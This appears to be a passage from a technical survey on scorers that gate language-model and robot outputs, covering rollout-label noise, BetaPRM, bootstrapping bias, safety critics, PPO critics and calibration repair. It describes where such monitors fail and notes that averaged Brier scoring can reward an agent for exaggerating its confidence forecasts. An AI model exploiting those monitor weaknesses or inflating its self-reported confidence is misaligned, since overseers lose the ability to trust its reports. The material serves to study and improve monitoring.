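When a prefix's true success rate is p = 0.5 and its label is the average result of K = 8 rollouts, the label's standard error is 0.18, so the label can easily be 0.3 or 0.7 instead of 0.5. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 takes 100 rollouts per prefix.

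The noise matters most when a prefix's true value is near the gate's threshold. Suppose a gate should release anything with a value of at least 0.5, and a prefix has a true value of 0.6. With eight rollouts, its label falls below 0.5 in 17% of cases and is exactly 0.5 in another 23%. With 128 rollouts, it falls below 0.5 only about 1% of the time.

Training on soft labels can average this noise out, because similar prefixes get labels that are too high about as often as too low. Rounding the labels to 0 or 1 before training prevents that. With the rule that one success in eight is enough, the best prediction is no longer V but the probability of at least one success, 1 − (1 − V)^8:

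| True value V | Score learned from hard labels |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.57 |
| 0.3 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.996 |
| 0.9 | almost exactly 1 |

A gate with a threshold of 0.5 on this scorer would release anything with more than about an 8% chance of success. This is one reason to expect process reward models to overestimate success. Wang and colleagues chose hard labels because they fit the standard software for training language models.

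A prefix labeled 0 can still lead to a success. If a prefix has a 10% chance of success, all eight rollouts from it will fail 43% of the time. Hariri and colleagues point out that discarding a prefix is safe only if the check is "sound", meaning that any prefix that fails it has no acceptable ending. Learned scores generally can't guarantee this.

A gate that reacts to sudden drops depends on how much a single step changed the odds of success, which is even harder to measure. He and Li (2026), in *Expected Reasoning-Step Return Unifies On-Policy Learning from Rewards and Teachers*, calculate how many rollouts are enough to tell whether a step helped or hurt. For a change of 0.1 and a 5% risk of error, their formula gives about 740 rollouts before the step and 740 after it, and halving the change quadruples both numbers. In their experiment, with 128 rollouts per prefix, the steps of successful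 solutions raised the chance of success by 0.032 on average. The standard error for one step can be as high as 0.06, so the estimate for a single step is often too noisy to be informative, although the average over thousands of steps is still useful.

### A known coin-flip or a guess

Cross-entropy training leads a scorer to give 0.5 to two very different kinds of prefix. In one, the generator is about to choose at random between a method that works and one that doesn't, so about half of all continuations succeed. In the other, the prefix contains a calculation that the scorer can't check, and nearly all continuations succeed if it is right and nearly none if it is wrong.

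*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* introduces BetaPRM, a process reward model that can distinguish these cases. After each step, it outputs two numbers. The first, μ, is the usual score. The second, κ, measures how closely the true success rate should lie around μ. Together they define a Beta distribution, a curve over the possible success rates from 0 to 1, with mean μ and standard deviation

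σ = √(μ(1 − μ)/(κ + 1))

For μ = 0.5, a κ of 99 gives a narrow peak with σ = 0.05. A κ of 2 makes every success rate equally likely, and a κ near 0 puts almost all the weight close to 0 and 1.

The training data record how many of 16 rollouts from each prefix succeeded. BetaPRM learns from this count, s, instead of only the ratio s/16. If the success rate follows the Beta distribution and each of K rollouts then succeeds at that rate, the probability of s successes is

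P(s) = C(K, s) × B(s + α, K − s + β) / B(α, β), with α = μκ and β = (1 − μ)κ

Here C(K, s) is the number of ways to choose s rollouts out of K, and B is the Beta function, a standard integral. The main part of the loss is −log P(s), so training favours values of μ and κ that make the observed counts likely. With μ = 0.5 and 16 rollouts, the probabilities are:

| κ | Exactly 8 succeed | All 16 succeed |
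|---|---|---|
| Very large | 19.6% | 0.0015% |
| 2 | 5.9% | 5.9% |

If prefixes of a certain kind always have about eight successes, a large κ gives a lower loss than a small one. If some have 16 and others none, a large κ gives an extremely high loss, so training lowers κ. κ therefore reflects how much success rates differ among prefixes that the scorer can't tell apart.

This only works with at least two rollouts per prefix. With one, the formula reduces to μ for a success and 1 − μ for a failure, whatever κ is, so copied grades can't train κ. Developers must also keep the counts. The BetaPRM researchers knew of only one public dataset with such counts, VisualPRM400K-v1.1, which covers problems with images. They trained on 565,096 of its solutions.

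A second term in the loss lowers κ when μ disagrees with the observed ratio. It raised accuracy by about one point on average, but it also makes κ harder to interpret. Even when μ is correctly 0.5, the ratio from 16 rollouts differs from it by about 0.1 on average by chance, so the term also lowers confidence in correct estimates.

The researchers compared BetaPRM with a standard process reward model built on the same four base models. Each scorer chose one of 16 solutions to each problem from four visual mathematics benchmarks. BetaPRM ranked solutions by their average μ, with a penalty for steps with high σ. Its average accuracy was 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points higher, depending on the base model. Some of this gain may come from tuning, since the penalty has two adjustable settings and the standard ranking has none. The two kinds of scorer were about equally good at detecting individual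 wrong steps.

They also used σ to decide when to stop sampling. The system starts with four solutions and stops if the best one is ahead even after allowing for uncertainty. Otherwise, it takes a strong competing solution, cuts it off before a doubtful step, and samples new continuations from there, up to a total of 16 solutions. This used 17% to 34% fewer tokens than always sampling 16 solutions and raised accuracy by 0.7 to 2.0 points.

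The comparison most relevant to the coin-flip problem replaced BetaPRM with a standard scorer and σ with √(μ(1 − μ)), which gives every score of 0.5 the same uncertainty. BetaPRM was more accurate in all eight tests, by 0.7 to 3.6 points, and used fewer tokens in seven. The change of scorer may explain part of the difference. None of these experiments tested a gate that releases or withholds single outputs, or checked whether true success rates fall within the predicted range as often as they should.

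If a gate can only release an output or hand it over, and the developer cares about average results, μ alone should determine the decision. σ becomes useful when the gate can get more information. A stronger scorer could settle the unchecked calculation immediately, but no scorer can settle the coin-flip, so the gate has to let the generator continue and check again. A low σ can be misleading on unfamiliar prompts, because κ is a prediction learned from the training data.

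### When a wrong step gets a good label

Suppose a model writes 7 × 8 = 54, and in 70% of continuations it corrects the mistake and reaches the right answer. The soft label for that step should be about 0.7, and the hard label will almost certainly be 1. The value 0.7 is the correct probability of reaching the right answer, but both labels are misleading as judgements of the step itself, which is wrong.

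Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, measured the consequences at Alibaba's Qwen team. They trained scorers on labels from rollouts, from a language-model judge and from people (PRM800K). One test was to pick the best of eight solutions. The other, ProcessBench, was to find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there is none. Its F1 score combines the accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions:

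| Source of labels | Training examples | Right answer, best of 8 | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

Of the three kinds of labels, rollout labels were the best for choosing answers and the worst for finding errors. A simple majority vote chose the right answer 66.2% of the time, more often than any of these scorers. The contrast was greatest on solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step. A scorer trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels found the wrong step in 3.8% of them, averaged over four sets of problems, compared with 38.2% for one trained on human labels.

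If a gate is only meant to save computation on runs that will fail, it can ignore mistakes that the generator later corrects. But those mistakes matter if people rely on the reasoning itself, as when a student studies a worked solution, or if they do harm before the generator corrects them. Final answers that are easy to guess are also a concern. On a multiple-choice question with four options, random guesses after a nonsensical prefix are right a quarter of the time, and at least one of eight rollouts will be right 90% of the time.

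Rollouts can also give a correct step a low label. The first step of a hard proof may be right, but if the completer rarely finishes the proof, the label will be close to 0. A gate meant to save computation should stop such an output if the generator is no better at finishing it, but a developer shouldn't take the low score as evidence of an error.

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues keep only the solutions for which the rollouts and the judge agree on where the first error is. This left about 40% of the data, and a scorer trained on it found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. They got the best results with hard labels, which count a step as correct if any rollout from it succeeds. Both choices suit a scorer of steps, but they would distort a forecast of the final result. The filter tends to remove cases where a solution recovers from a mistake or fails after a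 good start, which should have middling values, and hard labels inflate the values of the cases that remain. A developer who wants a forecast should keep all the data and use soft labels.

The two kinds of score should also be combined differently across steps. If each score is the probability that one step is correct, multiplying them gives a reasonable estimate for the whole solution. Scores trained on rollouts already predict the final result, and Zhang and colleagues found that the last score alone worked much better for them than the product or the minimum. If a rollout-trained score is 0.9 after each of ten steps, the product is 0.35, but the predicted chance of a correct result is still 0.9, and a gate should compare 0.9 with its threshold.

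## Bootstrapping error in scorers trained on their own predictions

Copied grades are noisy, and the rollouts that reduce the noise take a lot of computation. Bootstrapping, a method from reinforcement learning, avoids both problems by using the scorer's own prediction for the next prefix as the label for the current one. Only the last step needs a grade from the trusted standard. But an error in one prediction then becomes an error in the label for the prefix before it.

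### The temporal-difference update

Suppose an output has T steps and gets the final grade r. *Temporal-difference* (TD) learning moves each prediction a little way towards a target:

V(y_1:t) ← V(y_1:t) + α [V(y_1:t+1) − V(y_1:t)]

Here α is the step size, and the target is the current prediction for the next prefix. At the last step, the target is r instead. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) contrasts this with Monte Carlo learning, which trains on final results and so can't compute any target until the run ends.

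In the earlier word problem, the value is 0.66 before the choice of method, then 0.9 for the equation or 0.3 for trying numbers. One output sets up the equation and then makes a slip. Copying the final grade labels the opening prefix 0. TD labels it 0.9, because the scorer has learned from other outputs that the equation usually works. Both kinds of label average 0.66 over many outputs, but their variances differ:

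- Copied grades: 0.66 × 0.34 = 0.22
- TD labels: 0.6 × (0.9 − 0.66)² + 0.4 × (0.3 − 0.66)² = 0.09

*Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) proves the general result that if the prediction for the next prefix is exact, the TD label has the right average and its variance is no larger than that of the copied grade. The paper also proves that working backwards from the final grade in this way recovers the true value function, given unlimited data and a scorer that can represent that function.

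With a real scorer, the next prediction isn't exact. The TD estimate is therefore biased, though its variance is often smaller, as *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) explains. A method called TD(λ) lets the developer choose a compromise. Its target G is

G_t = (1 − λ) V(y_1:t+1) + λ G_t+1, with G_T = V(y_1:T) = r

Setting λ = 0 gives the TD update, and λ = 1 gives the copied grade. In between, the target is a weighted average of all later predictions and the final grade, with the grade weighted by λ^(T−t−1). With the common choice λ = 0.95, that weight is about 0.6% for a prefix 100 tokens from the end. Otherwise, the final grade can affect the target only through the scorer's own predictions.

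### How a small bias grows

Suppose the scorer's predictions always end up 0.01 above its labels. The score for the last unfinished prefix is then 0.01 too high. That inflated score becomes the label for the prefix before it, whose score is 0.02 too high, and the error grows by another 0.01 with each step back through the output. After 50 of these backups, the first prefix scores 0.5 too high. If the output has a 30% chance of success, its first prefix scores 0.8, and a gate with a threshold of 0.5 lets it continue.

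The damage depends on the errors having the same sign. If they were independent, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.01, their sum after 50 backups would have a standard deviation of only 0.07. But one network makes all the predictions, so it may well err in the same direction on similar prefixes.

A higher λ slows the growth. If each fit adds a bias b, the bias k steps from the end is

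b × [1 + (k − 1)(1 − λ)]

With b = 0.01 and λ = 0.95, the bias is 0.035 instead of 0.5 after 50 steps, but it reaches 0.51 after 1,000 steps. A setting that does little harm on short replies can therefore ruin the early scores on a long reasoning trace. With λ = 1, the bias stays at 0.01 for any length.

This error is hard to notice during training. Developers often monitor the *Bellman error*, the gap between a prediction and its bootstrapped label, which in this example is only 0.01 at every step. In a second example, a scorer gives 0.8 to every unfinished prefix of a generator's 50-step outputs. Its predictions match their labels exactly at 49 of the 50 steps, even though only 30% of the outputs succeed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) devotes a section to a model with zero Bellman error and a large value error. To find such a fault, a developer has to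 compare the scores of early prefixes with final grades.

### Maxima and unfamiliar continuations

Reinforcement learning is usually used to find the best possible behaviour rather than to evaluate existing behaviour, so Q-learning, a standard method, uses the highest predicted value among the possible next actions as its label. When the predictions are noisy, the highest one is likely to be an overestimate. If ten options are equally good and the noise in each prediction has a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest prediction is about 0.15 too high on average. The next backup takes another maximum, so this upward bias can grow along the sequence.

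The problem is worse when the maximum includes actions that never occur in the data. The scorer's predictions for these actions are guesses, Q-learning picks the highest one, and no recorded result corrects it. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (Kumar, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated this with a simulated running robot. A standard algorithm trained on a fixed set of expert runs earned negative returns, while its predicted values were large and positive. Adding more expert runs didn't fix the discrepancy.

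Their analysis starts from an inequality for the error ζ of the value estimates after training round k:

ζ_k(s, a) ≤ δ_k(s, a) + γ max E[ζ_k−1(s′, a′)]

Here s is the situation, a is the action, and s′ and a′ are the next situation and action. The new error in fitting the labels is δ, and γ is a discount factor that reduces the weight of later rewards. It is slightly below 1, so almost all of the old error carries over and adds to the new error. Kumar and colleagues bound the final error by a formula that multiplies the fitting error by γ/(1 − γ)², which is 9,900 for γ = 0.99, and by a coefficient that measures how far the permitted behaviour strays from the data. That coefficient is 1 if the only permitted behaviour is the one that produced the data, and it can be infinite if the data lack some permitted actions.

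The paper's remedy, BEAR, takes the maximum only over actions that the policy behind the data chooses with more than a minimum probability. In the paper's small grid-world test, evaluating only that policy reduced the spread of errors from rarely visited squares, but it couldn't discover a better route. A gate only has to predict how well the current generator will do, so it doesn't need to discover a better policy.

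### Which errors a gate inherits

A scorer that evaluates a fixed generator averages over what that generator does next and takes no maximum. If the training prefixes come from the same generator, the scorer also rarely has to judge unfamiliar continuations. That leaves the bias that accumulates along the sequence:

| Source of error | Fixed generator, its own outputs | Fixed generator, another model's outputs | Scores steer generation |
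|---|---|---|---|
| Bias carried backwards | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum over noisy scores | No | No | Yes |
| Continuations absent from the data | Rarely | Yes | Yes |

To steer the generator, the system can, for instance, sample ten possible next paragraphs and continue with the highest-scoring one. With the noise in the earlier example, the chosen paragraph's score is about 0.15 too high. Repeated choices can also lead to prefixes that the generator would rarely write by itself. The scorer also still predicts how the generator would finish without steering, even though the system will keep steering it. If the developer then retrains the scorer on steered outputs and uses the chosen paragraphs' scores as labels, the overestimates enter the training data.

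A gate that only stops outputs avoids most bootstrapping error, because the outputs it lets through continue as they would have without it. But stopped outputs never receive a final grade, so the developer has to let some low-scoring ones finish to keep the training data representative.

### Safety critics

Robotics researchers were using bootstrapped scorers as gates by 2020. One such scorer, a *safety critic*, predicts the probability that a robot will eventually fail, for example by falling over, if it takes a given action. The system blocks actions whose predicted risk is above a limit.

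*Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) first trains a critic to predict the risk of failure on an easier task where failures are tolerable. The training label is 1 for a failure and otherwise the critic's own discounted prediction for the next action. On the real task, the system samples several actions, removes those whose predicted risk is above a limit, and picks from the rest roughly as the robot's policy would. If no action passes, it takes the one with the lowest predicted risk. The critic learns from runs with the gate on because, without the gate, an unsafe early policy might crash after a safe action and make that action look dangerous.

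The gate reduced failures in three simulated tasks. A robot that had to reach a goal beyond two lava pits fell in about 1% of runs while learning. A four-legged robot learning to run faster fell about 5% of the time, about a third as often as without the critic. A robotic hand dropped a cube less often than with any other method, but the ungated version became better at turning the cube. When the permitted risk was raised from 0.05 to 0.2, the first robot went straight between the lava pits instead of walking around them.

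Srinivasan and colleagues also prove that the discounted probability of failure stays below the limit, under four assumptions:

- The critic's predictions are exact for every situation and action it has experienced.
- Any action that can lead directly to a failure does so with a probability above the limit.
- The earlier training covers everything the robot meets later.
- A safe action always exists.

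The first assumption rules out bootstrapping error, and Srinivasan and colleagues don't rely on any of the four in their experiments. The discount weakens the guarantee further. With a discount of 0.99 per step, a failure that is certain to happen in 200 steps has a predicted risk of only 0.13. A gate with a limit of 0.2 wouldn't react until the failure was about 160 steps away, which may not leave enough time to avoid it.

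*Recovery RL* (2020) hands control to a second policy whenever a violation is likely, rather than picking a safer action from the same policy. The second policy is trained only to return the robot to safety. The method learns which zones are dangerous from existing data before the robot starts its task. Compared with five earlier methods, it achieved a 2 to 20 times better trade-off between task successes and violations in simulation, and a 3 times better one on a physical robot. For text, this corresponds to a gate that passes a risky output to another model.

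### Overestimating risk on purpose

*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar et al., 2020) deals with unreliable predictions by making the critic pessimistic. It trains the critic with the usual bootstrapped loss plus a term that raises the predicted risk of actions the current policy would choose and lowers it for actions in the recorded data. Actions that the policy favours but that are missing from the data therefore get higher risk predictions. The gate draws up to 100 actions and takes the one with the lowest predicted risk, even if that risk exceeds the limit. A robot has to do something at every step, so this gate can't withhold an action the way a text gate can withhold a reply.

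The method comes with a bound that holds with high probability after each update of the robot's policy:

P(failure) ≤ χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) γ ε/(1 − γ)²

The developer chooses χ, the permitted failure rate. In this formula, ζ is the sampling error in measuring the old policy's failures, Δ is the critic's average overestimate, δ limits how much one update may change the policy, and ε is the largest average change in risk that the new policy's actions can cause in any situation.

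The bound can be too loose to limit a probability. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.01, the last term alone is 14. An overestimate Δ of 0.14 would cancel it. The guarantee therefore depends on the critic overestimating risk by enough, which a developer can't easily check because measuring Δ requires knowing the true risk.

In five simulated robot tasks, the method cut the rate of catastrophic failures by up to 50% compared with earlier approaches. Even with the permitted rate set to zero, quite a few failures occurred early on, when the critic was inaccurate. The average failure rate fell below the specified limit after about 500 episodes. Some failures are unavoidable when a critic is trained from scratch, because it learns to recognize failure only from examples.

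A text gate could likewise lower its scores on unfamiliar prefixes. This would reduce false releases but increase false blocks, and the scores would no longer be probabilities. If the penalty were the same for every prefix, raising the threshold would have the same effect and leave the scores interpretable. So the extra training is worthwhile only if the penalty is larger where the scorer is less reliable.

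### Critics on long reasoning traces

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method for language models, trains a generator using a critic that estimates the value of each prefix. The generator learns to favour tokens that lead to better results than the critic's estimate. The critic has the same task as a gate's scorer, so its failures are relevant even though developers usually discard it after training.

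In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) describe one such failure at ByteDance. When they trained a model with PPO on hard mathematics problems, its answers became shorter and its accuracy fell, which they traced to two causes. First, the critic started as a copy of a reward model trained only on finished answers, so it gave early prefixes low scores because they were incomplete. Its scores then rose as the text grew, although the average score of a fixed generator shouldn't rise, and the training rewarded early tokens for this apparent progress. Second, the final grade barely reached the early tokens at the usual λ of 0.95.

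Their repair trains the critic on outputs from a fixed generator before the main training, and uses λ = 1 for the critic throughout. The generator's own updates keep λ = 0.95, since lower variance speeds its learning. Accuracy on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rose from 5.6% to 49.0%. Pretraining the critic and setting its λ to 1 both contributed, so the gain doesn't measure the harm from bootstrapping alone.

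*VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) went further, making seven changes to PPO to improve value estimates and exploration. Its 32-billion-parameter model beat models trained with GRPO and DAPO, two leading methods that use no critic, on the 2024 AIME problems, so critics can be useful on long traces. But a better generator doesn't prove that the critic's values are accurate, and *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of VAPO* (2025), a theoretical critique, lists their accuracy among the method's potential limitations.

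*TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested PPO critics by estimating the true value at several points in each response from sampled continuations, then checking whether the critic's score moved in the same direction as this estimate between neighbouring points. The critic was right 50.34% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.91% at the last, compared with about 50% for guessing. In one response, the generator wrongly claimed that x = 0 was the only solution to an equation. The chance of a correct answer fell by 0.992, but the critic's score rose by 0.036.

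Bootstrapping can't explain this failure, because the critics learned from final outcomes. The changing generator isn't the whole explanation either, because the standard critics that Wang and colleagues trained for a fixed generator still got only 50.5% to 50.7% of the directions right. Small changes are hard to measure by sampling, but accuracy was still only about 51% on changes larger than the measurement noise.

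Their own critic outputs a change in log-odds at each token and adds the changes up. This follows from Bayes' rule:

log-odds after the token = log-odds before + log [P(token | success) / P(token | failure)]

In the word problem, the equation appears in 82% of correct outputs and 18% of wrong ones. This ratio of about 4.6 raises the odds of success from 1.94 to 9, or the probability from 0.66 to 0.9. This design raised the share of correct directions to 52.7%, and to 53.9% for the larger changes. It also improved the trained generators' mathematics scores by 7.0 and 8.4 points over PPO, so even a slightly better critic seems to help training.

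A scorer can have a respectable AUC because it detects hard prompts, even if it is poor at detecting where an answer goes wrong. Checking during generation then adds almost nothing to a check of the prompt. Not every scorer has this fault, since the probe that Davidov and colleagues trained on final outcomes clearly beat the gates that used only the prompt. Developers should therefore test how well a scorer separates good outputs from bad ones for the same prompt, as well as across prompts.

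*Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (Tran, Yao and Yu, 2025) avoids a learned critic. It samples several answers to each prompt and sets a prefix's value to the average grade of the answers that share it. With a 4-billion-parameter model, this method reached 91.0% accuracy on the MATH benchmark, compared with 87.4% for PPO. The averages have no bootstrapping bias, but once an answer has diverged from all the others, the value of each remaining prefix is simply that answer's grade. A gate using this method would also have to sample new answers for every prompt, so the averages are more practical for checking a scorer before use.

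### Bootstrapped and outcome-trained scorers compared

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, train a prefix scorer for text in both ways. The first method, CD-FUDGE, copies the final grade to every prefix. The second, CD-Q, uses this bootstrapped label:

label_t = Σ_z π(z | x, y_1:t) V(x, y_1:t, z)

Here z runs over all possible next tokens and π is the generator's probability for each. For a finished output, the label is the actual grade. The sum averages over all possible next tokens instead of using only the one in the data, which removes more noise than ordinary TD learning does. In the word problem, if the choice of method depended on a single token and the later values were exact, the label would be 0.66 every time. The label also doesn't take a maximum over tokens. The scorer has to score many one-token continuations that aren't in the data,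 but the unlikely ones get little weight.

CD-FUDGE works best on outputs sampled from the generator. CD-Q can learn from another source's existing outputs, but it needs the generator's token probabilities during training, which many providers of closed models don't reveal in full. Mudgal and colleagues prove that CD-FUDGE's training on copied grades converges to a stationary point of the loss measured against the true values, where small changes to the scorer no longer reduce that loss. For CD-Q, they cite a convergence proof for a modified version of the method.

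They use these scorers to steer a generator and measure how much reward the generator gains for a given drift from its original behaviour. This tests how well the scores rank continuations, but not whether they are accurate enough to use with a fixed threshold.

A bootstrapped scorer can rank prompts by how likely a model is to answer them correctly. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Already Knows*, used TD learning to train a small probe on a language model's hidden states. From the prompt alone, the probe predicted whether the model would answer correctly in all three attempts, with an AUC of 0.94 on MMBench and 0.93 on ScienceQA, two question sets that include images. However, unless the discount factor in their formula is set to 1, the score depends on the answer's length as well as its quality, so it isn't a probability of success.

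The clearest head-to-head comparison comes from robotics. Wu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model to predict from recent camera images whether a robot arm would complete its task. The training data were 1,600 runs, 890 of them successful. They trained one version with TD learning and another on copied final outcomes, and averaged the results over four groups of tasks:

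| Measure | TD learning | Final outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Scores rise during expert demonstrations | 0.84 | 0.37 |
| Scores fall when the demonstrations run backwards | 0.77 | 0.37 |
| Successful runs rank above failed ones (Kendall's τ) | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Squared error of the last score (lower is better) | 0.06 | 0.04 |

TD learning was far better on the first two measures, but these are better suited to evaluating a progress score than a forecast. If an expert almost always succeeds, the true probability of success could be high from the start and hardly rise. The ranking result is more relevant to a gate, and TD learning's advantage on it was largest for the longest tasks, at 0.93 against 0.80. Training on final outcomes did better on the one measure of numerical accuracy. None of the four measures tests whether early scores are at the right level, where accumulated bias would appear.

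Two details of the training also affect how far the result carries over. Wu and colleagues gave failed runs partial credit for resembling successful ones, so the scores aren't strictly probabilities of success. They also took the labels from a copy of the scorer that they updated every 16 training steps. Longer intervals generally made the scores worse because the labels were out of date.

The small dataset may explain part of TD learning's advantage. With 1,600 runs, the noise in copied grades is a serious problem, and it may be reasonable to accept some bias to reduce it. A developer who can sample and grade 100,000 short answers has much less noise to remove and should start with λ = 1. Bootstrapping is more attractive for robots or long agent tasks, where each complete run is expensive. In either case, the developer can train both versions on the same runs and compare their early, middle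 and late scores with the final grades of held-out runs.

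## Measuring and repairing calibration

To check whether a scorer's probabilities match outcomes, a developer needs outputs with known final grades that the scorer didn't train on. The developer groups these outputs by score, such as all those between 0.6 and 0.7, and plots each group's average score against the share of its outputs that turned out acceptable. In this plot, called a *reliability diagram*, the points for a calibrated scorer lie on the diagonal. If outputs with an average score of 0.65 were acceptable only 40% of the time, the scorer overestimates in that range.

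### ECE and the Brier score

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between score and outcome across the groups:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b/N) |s_b − a_b|

Here n_b is the number of outputs in group b, N is the total, s_b is the group's average score and a_b is the share that was acceptable. The *Brier score* needs no groups. It is the average squared difference between each score p_i and the outcome y_i, which is 1 for an acceptable output and 0 for an unacceptable one:

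Brier = (1/N) Σ_i (p_i − y_i)²

Lower is better for both. However, a scorer can get a perfect ECE by giving every output the same score. If 70% of outputs are acceptable and every output gets 0.7, there is only one group and its gap is zero, so the ECE is zero. A gate can't use these scores to separate acceptable outputs from unacceptable ones.

The Brier score for this constant prediction is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and it falls if the scorer learns to separate good outputs from bad ones. When all the outputs in a group have the same score, the Brier score splits into two parts:

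Brier = Σ_b (n_b/N)(s_b − a_b)² + Σ_b (n_b/N) a_b(1 − a_b)

The first part measures miscalibration. The second measures the uncertainty that remains within the groups, so even a perfectly calibrated scorer usually has a Brier score above zero. In the earlier word problem, exact values give a Brier score of 0.22 before the choice of method and 0.14 after it. The score drops only because the later prefix contains more information. Brier scores therefore aren't comparable between positions, or between prompt sets of different difficulty.

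The difference between the two measures also appears in real scorers. Agnihotri and Kapoor compared two models that estimate whether an answer is correct, after adjusting both with the same 100 labels. Their ECEs were almost identical (0.058 and 0.059), but the first model was a much better basis for a gate because it had a lower Brier score (0.184 versus 0.222) and a higher AUC (0.81 versus 0.71).

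### Errors near the threshold

Even a low ECE from an informative scorer can hide a bad gate. Suppose a scorer gives two different scores to 10,000 outputs:

| Score | Outputs | Actually acceptable | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 9,900 | 99% | 0 |
| 0.10 | 100 | 50% | 0.01 × 0.40 = 0.004 |

The ECE is 0.004, which looks excellent. A gate with a threshold of 0.5 blocks the 100 low-scoring outputs. From the scores, the developer would expect 10 false blocks, but there are 50. If the fallback is worth 0.3, the gate shouldn't block any of these outputs.

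The Brier score doesn't reveal the problem either. It is 0.0139, and correcting the score of 0.10 to 0.50 would lower it only to 0.0123. Both measures average over all outputs, and 99% of these outputs are far from the threshold. Average calibration error (ACE), a variant that weights each group equally, is 0.20 here. However, ACE can be very noisy because a group with five outputs counts as much as one with 5,000.

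The direct solution is to measure calibration among the outputs that the gate blocks or nearly blocks. A random sample of 1,000 outputs would contain only about ten low-scoring ones, so the estimate of how many of those are acceptable, as a share, would have a standard error of 0.16. If the developer instead grades all 100 low-scoring outputs, or 100 drawn from a larger supply, the standard error is 0.05.

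Calibration also has to hold at each position in the output. Suppose a scorer gives 0.5 to every prefix, but early prefixes lead to success 70% of the time and late ones 30% of the time. With equal numbers of each, the pooled ECE is zero. But a threshold of 0.6 stops early prefixes that usually succeed, and a threshold of 0.4 lets through late prefixes that usually fail. Errors can also cancel between kinds of prompt, as with the misalignment detector that looked calibrated only when its 31 benchmarks were pooled. So a developer needs separate calibration checks near the threshold for early and late prefixes and for each main kind of prompt. Passing these checks doesn't limit how many good outputs a gate stops over a whole run, because the gate can block an output every time it scores a prefix.

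### Scoring forecasts throughout a run

An agent can report its own probability of success after every step. Evaluators often reduce these forecasts to one number, such as their average, and calculate its Brier score. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) proves that this method can reward dishonest forecasts.

Suppose the true probability of success is 0.5 at the first step and 0.9 at the second. An honest agent's average forecast is 0.7, with an expected Brier score of 0.9 × 0.3² + 0.1 × 0.7² = 0.130. If the agent exaggerates the second forecast to 1.0, the average becomes 0.75 and the expected score improves to 0.113.

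Their alternative scores each forecast separately against the final outcome and then adds the results:

TPS = Σ_t w_t S(F_t, Y)

Here F_t is the forecast at step t, Y is the outcome and w_t is a positive weight that the evaluator fixes in advance. S is a *proper* scoring rule, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. The Brier score is proper, and so is the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. Raghu and colleagues prove that a forecaster maximises the expected total only by reporting the true probability, which is the value function, at every step. Their default weights decline steadily, for example 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in a four-step run, which suits a gate meant to save computation by stopping runs early.

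Another problem is that evaluating only finished runs can leave out many of the cases where the agent's forecasts are probably worst. Raghu and colleagues ran an agent on 500 tasks from WebShop, a simulated online shop. Excluding 192 runs that ended in malformed output, 163 finished and 145 hit the step limit. The unfinished runs were three times as long on average, which suggests their tasks were harder, but the agent's average confidence was almost the same in both groups.

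Raghu and colleagues extend their score to unfinished runs, but only if the reason for stopping is unrelated to how the run was going. A step limit can meet this condition, but a gate doesn't, because it stops runs that look likely to fail. As with training data, the developer has to let some of those runs finish. If a random tenth of them finish, each result should get ten times the usual weight.

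### Corrections that use only the score

The simplest repairs leave the scorer unchanged and convert its scores with a formula. *Platt scaling* fits two numbers, a and b:

corrected score = σ(a × log(p/(1 − p)) + b)

The slope a stretches or squeezes the scores, and b moves them all up or down. The developer chooses the values of a and b that make the observed outcomes most probable. Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted them on 1,024 graded answers to mathematics problems and got a = 1.04 and b = −0.56 for their main model. These values turn a score of 0.9 into 0.85 and a score of 0.5 into 0.36. An ordinary judge built on the same language model needed a much larger correction, which turned its 0.9 into 0.69. About a hundred labels can be enough, because there are only two numbers to estimate.

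*Temperature scaling* divides the log-odds of the score by a single fitted number, T, so it is Platt scaling with a = 1/T and b = 0. A temperature above 1 pulls all scores towards 0.5, which helps if a scorer is overconfident in both directions. But temperature scaling can't move a score across 0.5, so it can't correct a process reward model that gives 0.6 to prefixes that succeed 30% of the time. A gate with a threshold of 0.5 will make the same decisions after the repair as before.

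*Isotonic regression* assumes only that an output's chance of being acceptable doesn't fall as its score rises. Suppose outputs are split into four equal groups, from lowest scores to highest, and 20%, 50%, 40% and 80% of them are acceptable. Because the second group did better than the third, the method merges the two and gives both 45%. The result is a step function that can approximate any rising curve. It needs more labels than Platt scaling because the height of each step is estimated separately, and a step near the threshold may be based on only a few outputs.

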